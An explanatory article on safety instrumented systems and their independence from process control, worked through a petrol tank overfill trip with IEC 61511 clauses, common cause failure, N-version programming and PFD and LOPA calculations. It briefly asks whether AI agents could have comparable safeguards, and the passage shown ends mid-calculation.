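# Independent safety systems in industrial plants, and whether AI agents could have them

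## What an automatic trip does in a process plant

A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a set of instruments that shuts down all or part of an industrial process when a measurement shows that it has become dangerous. Refineries, chemical works, gas plants and fuel depots have them. The SIS is separate from the basic process control system (BPCS), the instruments, software and valves that continuously keep the plant running as its operators intend. The SIS may do nothing for years and then have to act within minutes. When it does, it automatically shuts a valve, stops a pump or opens a breaker, which is called a trip. Engineers have built plants this way for decades, but whether AI systems that take actions of their own could have the same kind of safeguard is a newer and much less settled question.

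IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, which include chemicals, oil refining, oil and gas production and paper making. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces Part 1 of the 2003 first edition of IEC 61511, including its definitions. A second edition, IEC (2016), has replaced the first.

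### One overfill, from the stuck gauge to the closed valve

At a fuel depot, for example, a pipeline might fill a 20 m high storage tank with petrol. A gauge measures the petrol level and sends the reading to a controller, which closes a control valve on the inlet pipe when the petrol reaches the normal fill level, say 18.5 m. The gauge, controller and control valve are part of the basic process control system (BPCS).

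A second level sensor sits near the top of the tank. It has its own logic, which controls a separate shut-off valve on the same pipe. The logic has a single rule, which is to shut the valve when the level reaches 19.5 m. The sensor, logic and valve together are the SIS, and the valve is the final element, the device that physically acts. The layout follows the drawing for new tanks in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published this guidance after petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in 2005 and the vapour exploded.

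Suppose the level rises 1 m an hour, and the gauge sticks at half past one in the morning, with 18 m in the tank. At two o'clock the petrol reaches 18.5 m and the control valve should close, but it stays open because the controller still receives a reading of 18 m. At half past two the level passes 19 m, where an alarm should alert the operator. The alarm stays silent because it uses the same gauge, an arrangement HSE expects to find at most tanks. At three o'clock the petrol reaches the second sensor's trip point. The logic cuts the current to the shut-off valve, which closes in perhaps a minute, during which the petrol rises another 2 cm. If that valve had stayed open, the tank would have overflowed at half past three.

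The SIS did not need to identify the stuck gauge, and did not do so, because its rule depends only on the petrol level. A bug in the controller's software, a control valve jammed open, or an operator who had lined up the wrong tank would have brought the petrol to the same 19.5 m. The rule covers all of these, as well as causes that no one thought of when designing the depot.

The standard has a term for each part of this example. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a large body of petrol that can escape and burn. A demand occurs when the dangerous condition arises and the trip is needed, as happened at three o'clock. The safe state is a condition of the plant in which the hazard cannot develop, here with no more petrol flowing in and the surface below the rim. The whole protective action, from the second sensor to the closed valve, is a safety instrumented function. One SIS can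 perform many such functions, each protecting against a specific dangerous event.

The "safe" state after a trip is therefore safe only from the hazard the trip was designed to prevent. The tank still holds thousands of cubic metres of petrol, and a leak at its base would need a different safeguard. A trip can also create hazards elsewhere. A valve that closes suddenly sends a pressure surge back along the pipeline, or into the flexible hose of a ship that is unloading, and HSE wants designers to prevent that. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires designers to look for states that are safe individually but hazardous in combination, such as several vessels releasing gas into the same flare at once.

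Once the valve shuts, it stays shut until someone resets it. Otherwise, drawing a little petrol from the bottom would bring the level back under 19.5 m, the valve would reopen, and the pipeline would keep filling a tank whose gauge still read 18 m. The standard also calls for a manual trip, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the final element without going through the logic.

### Why most trips act when the power goes off

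The shut-off valve on the tank needs power to stay open. In a common design, an electric current holds a small pilot valve in position, the pilot valve admits compressed air to a cylinder, and the air holds the main valve open against a spring. When the logic trips, it cuts the current, the air escapes, and the spring closes the main valve.

Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". They choose it because a severed cable, blown fuse, dead logic unit or failed air compressor then closes the valve, just as a real trip would. The depot loses part of a delivery, which costs money, but the tank does not overflow. If the valve instead needed current to close, a severed cable would leave the tank without protection, and perhaps no one would notice until the gauge stuck and the valve failed to close.

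The principle extends to whole sites. HSE's *Electrical power systems* advises that hazardous installations such as large chemical works should fail to a safe state when they lose electrical power. Most plant also fails safe when it loses utility supplies in general, according to HSE's *Reliability of utilities*.

Shutting everything off is not always safe. A reactor whose contents give off heat may need cooling water and stirring long after the feed has stopped. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, some safe states exist only while the process is still being controlled, and a plant may have to pass through several intermediate states to reach the final one. Some equipment also needs power to move to a safe position. A valve driven by an electric motor, for example, stays where it is when the power fails. For such parts, the standard requires a back-up supply, a check that the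 circuit is intact and a way to detect loss of power.

Designing a trip to de-energise makes many failures inconvenient rather than dangerous, but some hidden faults can still stop it from working. Corrosion can seize a valve so that the spring cannot move it, and a sensor can stick below the trip point just as the gauge did. HSE warns that overfill sensors may sit idle for long periods with undetected faults, so depots have to test them.

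### How much time the trip has

A correct trip that comes too late is worth nothing. The time available is the distance between the trip point and the overflow, divided by the speed at which the level rises:

(20 m − 19.5 m) ÷ 1 m per hour = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes.

Within that half hour, the sensor must register the level, the logic must respond, and the valve must close fully, but slowly enough to avoid damaging the pipeline. IEC 61511 includes the response time in the written requirements for the SIS, along with the trip point and the safe state, so designers have to set the response time before they choose the hardware.

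Real tanks can fill faster. In a worked example from HSE, a tank of 10,000 cubic metres, also 20 m high, takes in up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. At that rate the level rises 2.4 m an hour, so half a metre of margin would last twelve and a half minutes. The example uses a much smaller margin because it assumes that all flow stops two minutes after the sensor acts. In two minutes 40 cubic metres come in and the level rises 8 cm, which puts the trip point at 19.92 m. HSE describes this margin as a bare minimum, and says a depot might need more to allow for surges in the level and for petrol that expands as it warms.

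The two minutes also include time for an operator to close another valve from the control room if the trip fails, which looks tight. HSE allows five minutes for a person to respond to the ordinary high-level alarm on the same tank. In another example, where the tank has no automatic trip, the company allows ten minutes for each human response. HSE cautions that people need time to notice a problem, work out what it is and reach the right valve, and that they may hesitate if they expect criticism for stopping a delivery. It advises walking through the task with the operators, timing it, and then adding some time for uncertainty.

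Depots have a reason to keep the margin thin. On the tank in HSE's example, every 10 cm of margin below the rim gives up 50 cubic metres of storage that the company has paid for. A trip point half a metre down would give up 250 cubic metres, against 40 for the 8 cm margin. People choose the trip point years before it is needed, as a compromise between storage capacity and time to prevent an overflow.

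### The layers around the trip

The trip is one of several protection layers, which are safeguards that can each stop a given chain of events from ending in harm by themselves. The Bureau of Indian Standards text shows the layers as rings around the process and implies no ranking among them, but in a given accident they act in a rough order.

Process design comes before protective systems. If the pipeline company sends a batch smaller than the empty space in the tank, the tank cannot overflow, even if the instruments fail. IEC 61511 treats an inherently safe process as the best solution in most situations and protective systems as the way to handle the remaining risk.

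Control comes next, and is the ordinary work of the gauge and the control valve. HSE's *Control systems* distinguishes keeping a plant within its normal operating limits, which is the job of control, from keeping it within its safe limits. The tank's normal operating limit is 18.5 m and its safe limit is 19.5 m.

Next, an alarm alerts an operator. HSE counts the alarm as a layer of protection only as part of a complete loop of sensor, signal, operator and some means of stopping the flow. The operator has to observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out in the time available. If any element of the loop is also part of the initial fault, HSE advises leaving the alarm out of a simple risk calculation. The tank alarm fails this test when the gauge sticks, because the alarm relies on that gauge.

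The trip then activates at 19.5 m. Its final element is usually a valve, though a depot can also stop the supply pump. HSE accepts stopping the pump only where gravity will not keep petrol flowing through it at an unacceptable rate, and wants someone to close a valve by hand afterwards.

Relief devices are the next protection after the trip. On a pressure vessel, a spring-loaded valve opens at a set pressure, without electronics, and releases the contents to somewhere less dangerous. A petrol tank of this type has a roof vent that protects it against pressure and vacuum. The vent doesn't protect against overfilling, and HSE expects it to be one of the places where petrol escapes if the tank is overfilled.

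The remaining layers limit the harm from a spill they can no longer prevent. A containment wall around the tank, called a bund, holds the spilled liquid, but petrol vapour can drift over it. Detectors in the drains inside the wall can alert the control room, but only after fuel has escaped. The last layer is emergency response: evacuating the site, fighting fires and warning people who live nearby.

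The trip is the last layer that keeps the petrol inside the tank during an overfill. This is why HSE wants tanks of this kind to have an overfill system that is preferably automatic, and physically and electrically separate from the gauge.

In IEC 61511 terms, the safety function on the tank works in "demand mode", which means that a broken trip does no harm until the process or the BPCS also goes wrong. Likewise, a BPCS failure causes a spill only if the trip is broken too. As long as the trip is reliable and no single cause can disable both, the plant can use a fallible BPCS without having to prove that the gauge will never stick or that the control software is free of bugs.

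A petrol tank is an easy case for an automatic trip. A single measurement shows the danger, and people can set the limit in advance. Closing one valve makes the tank safe, and there is time to close it. If an AI system took the controller's place, engineers would have to establish each of these conditions again.

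## What makes a safety system independent of the control system

On the petrol tank, the fault that froze the gauge had no effect on the second sensor, its logic or its shut-off valve. A safety system is independent of a control system to the extent that faults in the control system don't affect it. The main threat to independence is common cause failure, in which a single cause disables two or more safeguards, or a controller and its safeguard. For example, a lightning strike could burn out both level sensors on the tank, or a technician could calibrate both from a drawing that gives the wrong height.

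Probability theory has an exact version of this idea. Two failures, A and B, are independent when

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of IEC 61511 calls failures dependent when multiplying their individual probabilities gives the wrong probability of them happening together. If the gauge and the second sensor are each faulty one night in 100, and their faults are independent, both are faulty one night in 10,000. But if half of each sensor's faults come from something that affects both at once, both are faulty about one night in 200. The text also defines common mode failure, in which two devices fail in the same way and give the same wrong result. For example, if two sensors both stick at 18 m, comparing their readings would not reveal the fault.

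### What IEC 61511 requires

A company does not have to build its basic process control system (BPCS) to IEC 61511. If it doesn't, clause 11.2.4 of the 2003 edition requires the BPCS to be separate and independent enough to preserve the functional integrity of the safety instrumented system (SIS), meaning its ability to do its job. The current wording instead requires the SIS to be separate from the BPCS, according to Ed Marszal, who reads it out in a podcast by his consultancy, Kenexis, and has worked since 1994 on ISA 84, the American committee for these systems. This change puts the duty on the SIS designers, who already have to follow the standard.

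The words "to the extent that" allow some sharing, and Marszal remarks that the standard starts "backpedaling" in the same sentence that requires separation. Notes to the clause allow the two systems to exchange operating information, and they let the BPCS use an SIS device if a BPCS failure cannot compromise the safety function. According to Marszal, most of the information flows from the SIS to the operators' screens, but operators routinely send reset and bypass commands the other way. A reset follows a trip, while a bypass is a deliberate and usually temporary disabling of a safety function. An accidental bypass leaves the plant without that protection, so designers have to guard the link.

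Clause 11.2.2 covers ordinary functions that run inside the SIS. For example, a shut-off valve often has position switches, and the SIS raises an alarm if the valve has not moved as commanded. The trip does not need this alarm, but if a fault in the alarm could stop the trip from working, the company must treat the alarm's hardware and software as part of the SIS and build them to the reliability required of the most demanding function they could affect. Under a note in the 2003 edition, an ordinary function is adequately independent if neither its failure nor programming access to it can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function.

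Clause 11.2.10 covers a single device used for both control and safety. If the device's failure would upset control of the process and so create a demand on the safety function, the 2003 edition forbids using the device in that function as well, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. Emerson, which sells control and safety systems, summarises the rule the same way. The failure that creates the demand may also leave the trip unable to respond. Marszal expects companies to use a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident, to show that the risk is acceptable.

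Another clause, numbered 9.5 in 2003 and 9.4 in IEC's 2017 consolidated text, applies to all the protection layers. The company must assess whether common cause and other dependent failures are unlikely enough, both between the layers and between each layer and the BPCS. The assessment must consider independence, diversity, physical separation and specific common causes. The standard's example is a process material that plugs both the relief valves and the SIS sensors, which can happen without any electrical connection between them because the same fluid touches both.

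According to the 2003 text, if this assessment is made during the first hazard study, common causes may be impossible to recognise because the designers have not yet chosen the equipment. If they later choose the same model of transmitter for the SIS and the BPCS, one defect could both create a demand on the SIS and disable its response. The company then has to reconsider how reliable the safety function needs to be.

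The second edition also expanded the rules on counting the BPCS as a protection layer. In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal explains them using the example of a fired heater, a furnace that heats a liquid as it flows through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst. The BPCS controls the flow. It can also sound an alarm when a tube gets hot and turn down the flame when the flow drops. If a fault in the flow control stopped the flow, the company may count either the alarm or the flame reduction as a protection layer, but not both. If the pump failed for reasons unconnected with the BPCS, the company may count both. Marszal's rule of thumb is that the two should have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices, and share only the central processor.

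### Five kinds of separation

Engineers use the word "independent" for several different properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

Physical separation means keeping the parts apart with distance or barriers, such as by using different cabinets and cable routes. It protects against fire, heat and electrical interference, which can easily reach two controllers in the same cabinet. It helps less when the cause of a failure is present in both places. For example, two flow instruments can each have their own tapping (the small opening through which an instrument senses the process), but the same dirty liquid can plug both.

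Functional separation means that no failure of a control task can stop a safety task, even if the two run close together. Marszal calls such tasks "non-interfering". He suggests keeping the valve-position alarm on a different page of logic from the trip, and connecting its wires away from the trip's wires.

Diversity means performing the same function in different ways, using either a different physical method or a different design. The tank might have a gauge that floats on the petrol and a second sensor that detects the petrol by a change in vibration. A defect in the float design would then leave the second sensor working. Two identical floats on opposite sides of the tank would be physically separate but not diverse, so the same defect could disable both.

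Separate access for changes limits who can alter the safety system, and from where. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry body's guidance for companies that buy these systems, says that engineers change the BPCS far more often than the SIS. Each change could introduce a mistake. If an engineer adjusting a control setting has no access to the trip logic, the mistake stays in the BPCS, and the trip can still deal with its consequences.

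The last kind is separation of people. An engineer who misunderstands the process can build the same mistake into both the control program and the trip. The 61508 Association prefers separate teams to design the two systems, with separate documents and test procedures. IEC 61511 requires every SIS to undergo at least one functional safety assessment, an evidence-based investigation of how much safety the system achieves. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person who was not on the project's design team.

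The company must carry out one such assessment before the hazard is present, which for the tank means before any petrol arrives. The team confirms that a hazard study took place and that someone resolved its recommendations. It also checks that the SIS matches its written specification, and that operators and maintenance staff have their procedures and training. The company must give the team any relevant information it asks for. Training slides from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE (2022), also list an assessment after every modification and others at intervals through the system's life. These later assessments take place after the original project is over, so the assessor must be independent of the people who operate and support the SIS.

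The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines an independent person, an independent department and an independent organisation, the last of which has separate management and resources. The basic rule requires only one person from outside the design team. That person can work for the same company and may want the plant to start on time as much as their colleagues do.

### From an air gap to a single box

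The 61508 Association gives five reasons for keeping the SIS separate from the BPCS:

1. It reduces common cause, common mode and systematic failures, and limits the effect of BPCS failures on the SIS. A systematic failure is one that a mistake in specification, design, software or procedure has built in.
2. It leaves engineers free to change, maintain and test the BPCS.
3. It makes the SIS easier to validate and assess.
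4. It supports access control and cyber security, so that changes to the BPCS do not affect the SIS.
5. It reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound.

Several of these reasons are as much about effort as danger. In a combined system, the company would have to treat the whole BPCS as safety equipment. Marszal says this generally makes a plant impossible to run, because every change to a control setting would need formal approval and paperwork. Separating the systems limits these requirements to a small part of the equipment.

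The association's guidance concentrates on the logic unit, and describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What stays separate | What the two systems share |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Logic units, input and output modules, networks, programming software and workstations; often the suppliers too | No control equipment, though still the same process and site |
| Interfaced | The same equipment as in an air-gapped system | A data link between the logic units, typically a simple serial cable |
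| Integrated | Logic units, input and output modules | A network; sometimes similar hardware and one engineering workstation |
| Common | Input and output modules; in some products, processors and safety communications | The logic unit and, most likely, the workstation; sometimes the equipment rack |

Engineers program the logic from a computer called an engineering workstation. In 2017 the 61508 Association called the air gap a "legacy concept". It found that integrated systems were becoming more widespread, while there were still few common systems.

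The case for integration is partly financial and partly technical. Two systems from different suppliers probably have different designs, which gives some assurance against shared faults, but the difference is incidental and nobody may have checked it. The supplier of an integrated system can create the difference deliberately by using different hardware and software for the safety functions. It can also run them on separate processors and protect safety messages against errors on the shared network. An outside body can then examine the design and certify it to IEC 61508. Some integrated systems also have better automatic diagnostics, which reveal faults that might otherwise stay hidden until the safety system is needed. *Integrated but separate*, an article in ABB Review, the magazine of a company that sells such equipment, says that ABB designed its safety controller for safety from the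 outset and did not adapt it from a control system.

Certification covers the product as the supplier delivers it, but the plant's own staff then program, test and modify it for twenty years. The 61508 Association warns that one person or team may do this work for both the control and safety systems, so companies need extra care to keep procedures and documents separate. It also says that cyber risk rises with integration. Thomas Menze, in *Functional Safety: Separation or Integration*, adds that a plant operator finds it difficult to identify the shared components of an integrated system without outside help. A technician can check an air gap by following the cables, but in a common system the evidence of separation is inside the supplier's design, so the plant has to rely on the certificate.

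The supplier's argument seems strong for hardware faults in an integrated system with separate logic units. It is weaker for a common system, where control code and safety code may run on the same processor. The 61508 Association accepts that a common system can have advantages in some circumstances, but says it may require significant additional technical and organisational measures. Those measures offset some of the effort saved by combining the systems.

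### Sharing a sensor, a valve, a controller or a workstation

Plants cannot always separate the two systems completely, as the safety consultancy exida acknowledges in its webinar *Assessing Common Cause for BPCS Shared Components* (2020). They also choose to share field equipment between the systems. Emerson lists the benefits as lower installation costs, less wiring, simpler piping and fewer points where vapour can leak.

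A shared sensor is the clearest example of why control and safety systems should not share equipment. An article by Kenexis describes a fired heater in which one flow transmitter serves both the flow controller and the trip that cuts off the fuel gas at low flow. Suppose the transmitter's tappings freeze and the reading sticks slightly above the flow the controller is trying to maintain. The controller closes the control valve slightly to reduce the flow. The reading does not change, so the controller keeps closing the valve until nothing flows through the tubes. The trip receives the same false reading, so it leaves the burners on. The same fault has both created the need for the trip and disabled it. Kenexis says the standard excludes this arrangement outright, but the 2003 wording of clause 11.2.10 allowed an exception where an analysis found the risk acceptable.

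A safety trip with its own transmitter can share the reading with the basic process control system (BPCS) without harm if the BPCS only displays it and the connection cannot disturb the signal. A BPCS fault then need not affect the trip. Because the controller uses a different instrument, a frozen trip transmitter disables the trip but does not also cause the controller to drive the process into a state where the trip is needed.

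Sharing a valve causes much the same problem as sharing a sensor. If the petrol tank had only one inlet valve, closed by both the controller and the trip, and that valve jammed open, the level would rise past the normal fill point and the trip would be unable to stop it. Plants sometimes give the trip its own pilot valve, which releases the air that holds the main valve open. The trip can then close the main valve even when the controller is faulty, but not when the main valve itself has seized.

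The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says that layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a common method of calculating risk from independent layers, does not allow a shared final element. LOPA treats everything the control loop uses, from the sensor's tappings to the valve, as part of the BPCS. A fault tree can represent the sharing, but the institute says that nearly everyone who tries this makes mistakes, particularly in modelling human errors. If so, the exception in clause 11.2.10 depends on a calculation that few companies do well.

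Several safety functions can share a valve much more easily. On a fired heater, high fuel pressure, low fuel pressure and low air flow can all trip the same fuel valves. A valve that fails to close does not cause any of those conditions. The standard allows this as long as the valve meets the requirements of the most demanding function that uses it.

Many control systems have a standby controller, which runs the same program as the main one and takes over if it fails. A note in the current edition says the standby is not an independent second layer. The Kenexis podcast lists what the two controllers share: the circuit board that connects them, the built-in software, the diagnostics and the mechanism that transfers control. The standby takes over only when the diagnostics detect a failure, so it does not step in if the main controller keeps producing plausible but wrong outputs. If the control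 program contains a mistake, the standby has the same mistake. A standby controller keeps the plant running through many hardware faults, but it protects against few of the faults for which the plant has a trip.

If the control system and the safety system share an engineering workstation, one person can use it to change both, even when their logic units are physically separate and work perfectly. The 61508 Association expects such a workstation to have access protection against inadvertent changes, and notes that a plant can buy two workstations if it prefers. Under the 2003 note on programming access, a shared workstation is acceptable only if its access protection works. Protection against accidental changes may not stop an intruder. IEC 61511 also requires a functional safety assessment of the tools that engineers use to develop a safety system.

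A bypass switch can create the same kind of link. Marszal gives the example of one switch that disables several devices at once. If someone leaves the bypass on after maintenance, all of them stay out of service, even if their sensors and wiring are separate.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A copy of a program repeats the original's mistakes, so in 1978 computer scientists proposed having several teams write programs from the same specification, a method called N-version programming. The programs run in parallel and a voter compares their outputs. With three versions, two correct ones outvote one that is wrong. The method is modelled on duplicated hardware, but a later study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, points out why the comparison may not hold. Hardware often fails through physical wear, which can affect one component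 and not its neighbour. Software does not wear out. It fails because of design faults, and separate designers may introduce the same ones.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, put the assumption to a direct test. Programmers at two universities independently prepared 27 versions of a program from one specification. Each version then went through one million automated tests, according to the engineer Jack Ganssle, who describes the experiment on his blog. The hypothesis was that the versions would fail independently, so that the number of shared failures would be no greater than chance predicts. Suppose two versions each fail on 100 of the million inputs. The expected number of inputs on which both fail is then

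1,000,000 × (100 ÷ 1,000,000)² = 0.01.

Shared failures between such a pair should almost never appear.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The 1986 paper rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level. This is probably because some parts of a problem are harder than others, so capable programmers make mistakes in the same places even when they work alone. Voting between versions gives no protection when most of them make the same mistake.

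Advocates of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complain that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. They say the experiment tested one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent, and their original conclusion applied only to "the particular problem that was programmed". The experiment used one specification, and another might have produced more or fewer shared failures. A second version can still catch some errors, because programs that fail together more often than chance predicts can still fail separately much of the time. But the result does undermine the practice of multiplying the failure probabilities of two programs on the grounds that different people wrote them.

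More testing would not necessarily justify that practice. Butler and Finelli argue in the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence where the required reliability is extremely high. Failures are then so rare that nobody could run enough tests to measure how often they coincide. They also find the subjective arguments too weak to support taking independence as an axiom.

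For decades, cost discouraged most companies from trying N-version programming, since writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are now experimenting with many versions written from one specification. The versions are useful only if they fail on different inputs, and versions from the same model may share its errors.

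All 27 programs in the experiment also started from the same document. If the specification for the petrol tank gave the trip point as 20.5 m, half a metre above the rim, every version of the trip program that correctly followed it would trip only at a level the petrol could never reach, and a vote among them would not reveal the mistake. An assessor who goes back to the hazard study and checks the height of the tank is the person most likely to find it.

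## How much risk a trip removes

Companies decide how reliable a trip must be by multiplying the failure probabilities of the safeguards around it. The result is accurate only to the extent that those safeguards fail independently. A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. A trip with a PFD of 0.01 fails once in every 100 demands on average, so it makes the accident 100 times rarer, which engineers call a risk reduction factor of 100.

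IEC 61511 sorts safety instrumented functions into four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives these ranges:

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | more than 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | more than 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | more than 1,000, up to 10,000 |
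| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | more than 10,000, up to 100,000 |

A SIL applies to a whole function, from the sensor to the final element, so an excellent logic unit cannot make up for a poor valve. The table covers functions that act only on demand, like the tank's trip. For functions that must work all the time to keep a plant safe, the standard defines SILs by the rate of dangerous failures, and SIL 1 means between one failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million hours.

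### What the tank needs

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) starts from a fault that could lead to an accident and an estimate of how often it occurs. The analyst multiplies that frequency by the PFD of each independent protection layer. If the harm also depends on outside circumstances, such as a source of ignition or people nearby, the analyst multiplies by their probabilities too. HSE calls these circumstances conditional modifiers. The result is the frequency of the accident, which the company compares with a target.

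In this example, the petrol tank is the same as before except that the alarm has its own level sensor, so a stuck gauge no longer disables it. All figures in the example are illustrative.

- The BPCS fails in a way that would overfill the tank 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
- The operator's response to the alarm has a PFD of 0.1.
- The probability that the vapour ignites while people are within reach is 0.1.
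- The company will accept such an accident at most once in 100,000 years.

Without a trip, the frequency of the accident is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 per year,

or once in 1,000 years. The trip has to make it 100 times rarer:

required PFD = 0.00001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.01.

This is the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Asking only for SIL 1 would be a mistake, because a trip with a PFD of 0.09 would also qualify.

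A tank can also overfill because an operator lines up the wrong one. HSE wants companies to add up the frequencies from all the starting faults before comparing the total with the target. If operators' mistakes were as frequent as BPCS failures and the same layers protected against them, the trip would need a PFD of 0.005.

The ignition figure is especially weak. HSE reports that some companies have used a probability of 0.3 from a textbook, but that figure comes from blowouts at offshore wells. For a release like the one at Buncefield, HSE expects the probability of ignition to approach 1 as the cloud grows. If ignition were certain and someone were always nearby, the trip would need a PFD of 0.001, ten times better than the first answer. The presence of people may also depend on the overflow, because a company that sends an operator to investigate a high level puts a person in the cloud,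 and the operator's vehicle could ignite it.

Analysts have often handled such figures badly. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined studies that fuel storage companies had submitted to HSE after Buncefield. They reviewed seven in detail, taking each company's description of its site at face value. Most of the studies used some inappropriate or highly uncertain data. In only one did the analysts check how changing an input affected the result, and they varied just one input. Another study gave a risk target of one in a million without making clear what the risk was, or to whom.

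Some of the studies also split a starting fault into several steps and multiplied the steps' probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose an operator chooses the wrong tank and doesn't notice when checking, and a colleague also misses the mistake. If each error has a probability of 0.1, multiplying them gives 0.001 for all three. But if a misleading label on the tank caused all three errors, the true probability could be close to 0.1.

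The UK Health and Safety Executive's list of common errors in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) includes ignoring common cause failures and applying a risk target meant for all hazards combined to a single event. If a worker is exposed to ten tanks, and each just meets a target of 1 in 100,000 a year, the worker's total risk is 1 in 10,000 a year.

Most of the studies still recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling. Chambers and colleagues thought this was a good position, given the problems they had found. LOPA seems reliable enough to show that a tank needs a good trip, but much less able to show that a PFD of 0.01 is enough and 0.003 is unnecessary.

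### How often to test the trip

Some faults in a trip are obvious immediately because they shut the plant down for no reason. The dangerous faults stay hidden. For example, a valve that has seized open looks the same as a working one while the plant is running, because both are open. The fault goes unnoticed until the trip is needed and the valve fails to close, or until technicians find it in a proof test, a periodic test for hidden faults.

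Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults arise, and T the time between proof tests. Suppose each test finds every fault, and technicians repair the trip at once. The probability that the trip has become faulty by a time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. A demand can come at any moment between two tests, so the PFD is the average of λt over the interval:

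PFD ≈ (1/T) × ∫ λt dt from 0 to T = λT/2.

Put another way, a fault stays hidden for half the test interval on average.

Suppose the tank's sensor develops 0.5 hidden dangerous faults per million hours, its logic 0.05 and its valve 1.5. Any one of these faults disables the trip, so the rates add up to 2.05 per million hours, or about one fault in 56 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests

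PFD ≈ 0.00000205 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.009.

The trip just meets the requirement of 0.01, and the accident happens once in 111,000 years. If the depot tests the same equipment only every three years, the PFD rises to 0.027 and the accident happens once in about 37,000 years, which misses the tank's target by a factor of nearly three.

The valve accounts for almost three quarters of the total PFD. Even a logic unit that never failed would reduce the PFD only from 0.0090 to 0.0088, so spending money on the logic unit would make this tank only slightly safer.

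The chance of failure also rises steadily between yearly tests, from almost zero just after one test to 0.018 just before the next. The SIL bands refer to the average, so the trip can meet its target even though its chance of failure is above 0.01 for nearly half of each year.

Real tests do not find every fault. For example, a technician might confirm that the valve moves to its closed position without checking that it stops the flow. Suppose the yearly tests find 90% of faults, and the rest remain hidden until the depot overhauls the trip after ten years. The PFD becomes

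0.9 × λ × (1 year) ÷ 2 + 0.1 × λ × (10 years) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.017.

The 10% of faults that the tests miss contribute more than the 90% they find. Time out of service also contributes. If a depot bypasses the trip for one day a year while still filling the tank, that day adds 1 ÷ 365, or 0.0027, which pushes the original 0.009 over the limit.

### Two valves and three sensors

A depot that cannot test its devices more often can install extra ones instead. The simplest arrangement, called one out of two, has two devices that can each do the job alone. For example, the inlet pipe can have two shut-off valves, one after the other. Closing either valve stops the petrol, so both have to be faulty for the trip to fail.

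Safety systems often use two-out-of-three voting. Three sensors measure the level, and the system trips when any two read above the trip point. A sensor stuck at a low reading cannot prevent the trip, because the other two can still trigger it. The arrangement also keeps a single false high reading from stopping a delivery, which matters because false trips cost money.

If the faults are independent, the probability that both devices in a pair are faulty at time t is (λt)². Averaged over the test interval T, this is (λT)²/3. A two-out-of-three system fails when both sensors in any of its three pairs are faulty, so its average probability of failure is three times as large, or (λT)².

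With yearly tests, λT for the tank's valve is 0.013. One valve has a PFD of 0.0066, and two independent valves together would have a PFD of about 0.00006. Adding the second valve would appear to reduce the PFD of this part of the trip by a factor of more than 100.

The two valves handle the same petrol, however, and probably share an air supply and a maintenance team. Engineers allow for this with a common cause factor, written β, which is the share of a device's faults that come from causes affecting both devices at once. If β is 10%:

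common cause faults: 0.1 × λT/2 ≈ 0.00066

independent faults: (0.9 × λT)²/3 ≈ 0.00005

total: about 0.0007.

Common causes account for 0.00066 of the remaining PFD, more than nine tenths of it. The second valve has cut the PFD of this part of the trip by a factor of about nine, a large improvement but far less than a factor of 100. A third valve would remove nearly all of the other 0.00005 but would not reduce the common-cause share.

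β therefore matters far more than the number of valves, but it is hard to measure because pairs of devices rarely fail together. IEC's draft revision of its guidelines for IEC 61508 (IEC, 2025) has engineers estimate β by scoring the equipment. The method covers only hardware and uses one table for logic and another for sensors and final elements.

With a β of 10% throughout, the whole trip has these PFDs:

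| Arrangement | Yearly tests | Three-yearly tests |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, one valve | 0.0090 | 0.027 |
| One sensor, two valves | 0.0031 | 0.0096 |
| Three sensors voting two out of three, two valves | 0.0012 | 0.0038 |

A second valve would let the depot test every three years and still just meet its target of 0.01. The last arrangement has five field devices instead of two, but even with yearly tests it stays in the SIL 2 band.

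The depot's system trips only when at least two of its three sensors signal danger, which protects against false trips. It is barely less reliable than a system with two sensors, either of which can trip it. With yearly tests, their PFDs are 0.00023 and 0.00022 respectively. The figures are close because common-cause failures account for most of both.

### One sensor for everything

Now suppose the depot saves money by using one level sensor for the controller, the alarm and the trip, and faults in this sensor cause half of the control failures. When the sensor sticks, the controller keeps filling the tank, the alarm stays silent and the trip does not act. Nothing is left to multiply by except the chance of ignition with people present:

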